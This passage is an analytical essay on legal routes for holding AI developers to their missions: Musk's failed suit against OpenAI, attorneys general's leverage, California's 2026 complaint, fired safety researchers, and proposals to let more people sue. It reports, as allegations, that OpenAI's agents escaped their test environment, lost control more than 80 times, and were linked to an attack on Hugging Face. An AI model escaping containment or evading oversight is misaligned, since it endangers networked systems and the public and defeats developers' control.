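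Musk asked for far more than a stockholder could expect to win in a suit over how directors balanced competing interests. He wanted the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

To hold a charity to its purpose, a donor generally has to show that the gift came with a condition or that the charity made a promise in return. OpenAI argued that Musk's money came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. Its lawyers also said that he himself had pushed for a for-profit company, left after failing to gain control of it, and sued only once he owned a competitor, xAI.

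On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue because he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had taken value that belonged to the charity, or whether Musk's gifts carried conditions. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If he wins there, he will probably still have to prove his claims in court.

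Musk also complained that the ruling gave people a licence to loot charities as long as they kept quiet for a few years. He overstates this, because the time limit usually starts only when the claimant knew or should have known what was happening, and the jury found that he knew. But a fixed time limit works badly when a company's purpose changes gradually. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019 and removed the caps in 2025. A donor who waited to see whether the first change would harm the mission might be too late to challenge it.

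Musk, who owned a rival, had the money and motive to sue, but he also had a reason to want OpenAI broken up whether or not it had betrayed its purpose. OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The trial was still useful to the public because it produced hundreds of pages of private messages and Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's two requests for a delay. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* had earlier used Musk's allegations to press California's attorney general to investigate.

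### Attorneys general and their power over charities

An attorney general can press OpenAI to keep to its mission without owning shares in it or having given it money. When Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to its board in 2025, they said its recapitalization was "subject to review" because they had to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. In the same letter, they raised reports of chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children and argued that OpenAI had to avoid harming people before it could claim to benefit humanity. Their authority over a charity's assets thus gave them a way to press OpenAI about an ordinary commercial product.

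Attorneys general also have interests of their own. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists three things Bonta secured: the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The last is good for the state's economy but has no obvious connection to a mission to benefit all of humanity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the AI industry brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official who pushed either company too hard would risk some of that money.

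Charity law gives attorneys general no comparable hold over Anthropic, because no nonprofit controls it. Only the company and certain large groups of stockholders can enforce its trust agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Nevada lets its attorney general sue a public benefit company that drifts from its mission, but Delaware does not. (Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but nobody is likely to close a trillion-dollar company over whether its board balanced three interests properly.)

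### What California accuses OpenAI of

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks.

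The claim under California's Unfair Competition Law concerns unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices. The state says OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. To win on that point, the state has to prove what OpenAI promised and what it did, which is much easier than proving that a board failed to benefit humanity.

The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the possible harm to everyone with a computer on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Courts have sometimes treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before it exploded, and Bonta's reasoning is similar. OpenAI can reply that developers learn to control dangerous models by researching them, and that the known damage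 was limited.

In the complaint, Bonta asks a court to restrain a company, arguing that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Anthropic started with the same externality argument in 2023, but used it to justify redesigning a company.

Neither claim depends on OpenAI having a mission. Bonta could bring the same case against Google or Meta if their agents did the same things, and he could win without showing that any director of the foundation had been unfaithful to its purpose. OpenAI could also win even if it had badly neglected its mission, as long as it had misled nobody and endangered too few people to create a nuisance.

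Whether the penalties alone would trouble OpenAI depends on how the court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted each user whom OpenAI had misled, a million users would mean $2.5 billion from each defendant. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and, probably more important, to change how it tests models.

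According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

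States without authority over OpenAI's charity have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. By November, at least eight states were suing over the chatbot. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states that demanded more openness from OpenAI. These officials have more reason to act on harm that voters can see, such as harm to children or a hacked network, than to spend years on a danger that has not hurt anybody in their state.

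### The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees often know about a danger long before an attorney general does, but they can't sue a company for neglecting its mission. They can warn managers or the authorities, speak publicly, or leave.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

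The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, the independent evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a legitimate confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and the same rule can keep bad news inside the company. To judge the case, outsiders would need to see what the three told METR and what OpenAI's policies allowed them to tell it. Colleagues who also lack this information may decide it is safer to tell evaluators less.

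California's SB 53 might not protect researchers who take their concerns to METR, even if they are right, because METR is neither a public authority nor one of their managers. OpenAI's November agreement with METR gives staff a clearer channel for sharing information, though only within the agreed scope.

Staff can still provide evidence for people who can sue. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Wiblin argues that journalists, outside experts and staff who object loudly can act when events move too fast for governments to respond. That seems right about speed, but it asks a lot of staff, who may lose their jobs and any stock they have not yet received, while mostly strangers benefit from their warnings.

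### Letting more people sue

An AI developer's directors owe outsiders no duty to pursue the company's public purpose. A patient whose hospital lost its records in an AI-assisted attack could therefore sue for the injury, but not over the directors' neglect of that purpose. Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue Anthropic's board for such neglect.

Advocacy groups have therefore turned to other areas of law. On 12 November 2026, four days before California's suit, Public Citizen and three other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the groups, like California, allege a public nuisance. In California a private party can sue over a public nuisance only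 if it has suffered some special injury of its own, a requirement that Bonta does not face. The groups' request to halt an entire industry's new models also goes much further than his, which is for safer testing at one company.

*Engines of External Governance* (2026) argues that nonprofits have become some of the most important outside influences on how companies are run, through lobbying, litigation, stockholder proposals and public shaming. A nonprofit can shame Anthropic if it breaks a promise, even without owning shares in it, but the company can choose to put up with the criticism.

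Delaware could give outsiders a real claim by letting its attorney general enforce a public benefit company's mission, as the Future of Life Institute says Nevada does. It could go further and let people materially affected by a company sue its directors, who already have to consider those people's interests.

The usual objection is that more plaintiffs would bring more opportunistic suits. This is a particular concern for AI companies because their missions are so broad. Plaintiffs could sue a company for releasing a model that helps hackers or for withholding one that helps doctors. Even a weak suit can be worth money. If a weak claim had a 2% chance of delaying a release worth $2 billion, it would cost the company $40 million on average, so the company would do better to settle for $5 million. Rivals could also sue just to cause delay.

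Leaving enforcement to attorneys general would avoid most of these problems, since they can't keep settlement money for themselves and are accountable for how they use their time. But the public would then depend on officials who may also want the company's jobs and taxes. Another option is to let private groups sue, but only for court orders and only over specific written promises, such as a commitment to test every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A judge could decide whether a company had kept that promise without deciding what benefits humanity.

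Companies would then have a reason to promise less, as OpenAI did when it wrote a separate, weaker safety framework for regulators. A legislature could prevent that by setting some of the promises itself, but it would be writing a safety law that could also bind companies with no stated mission.
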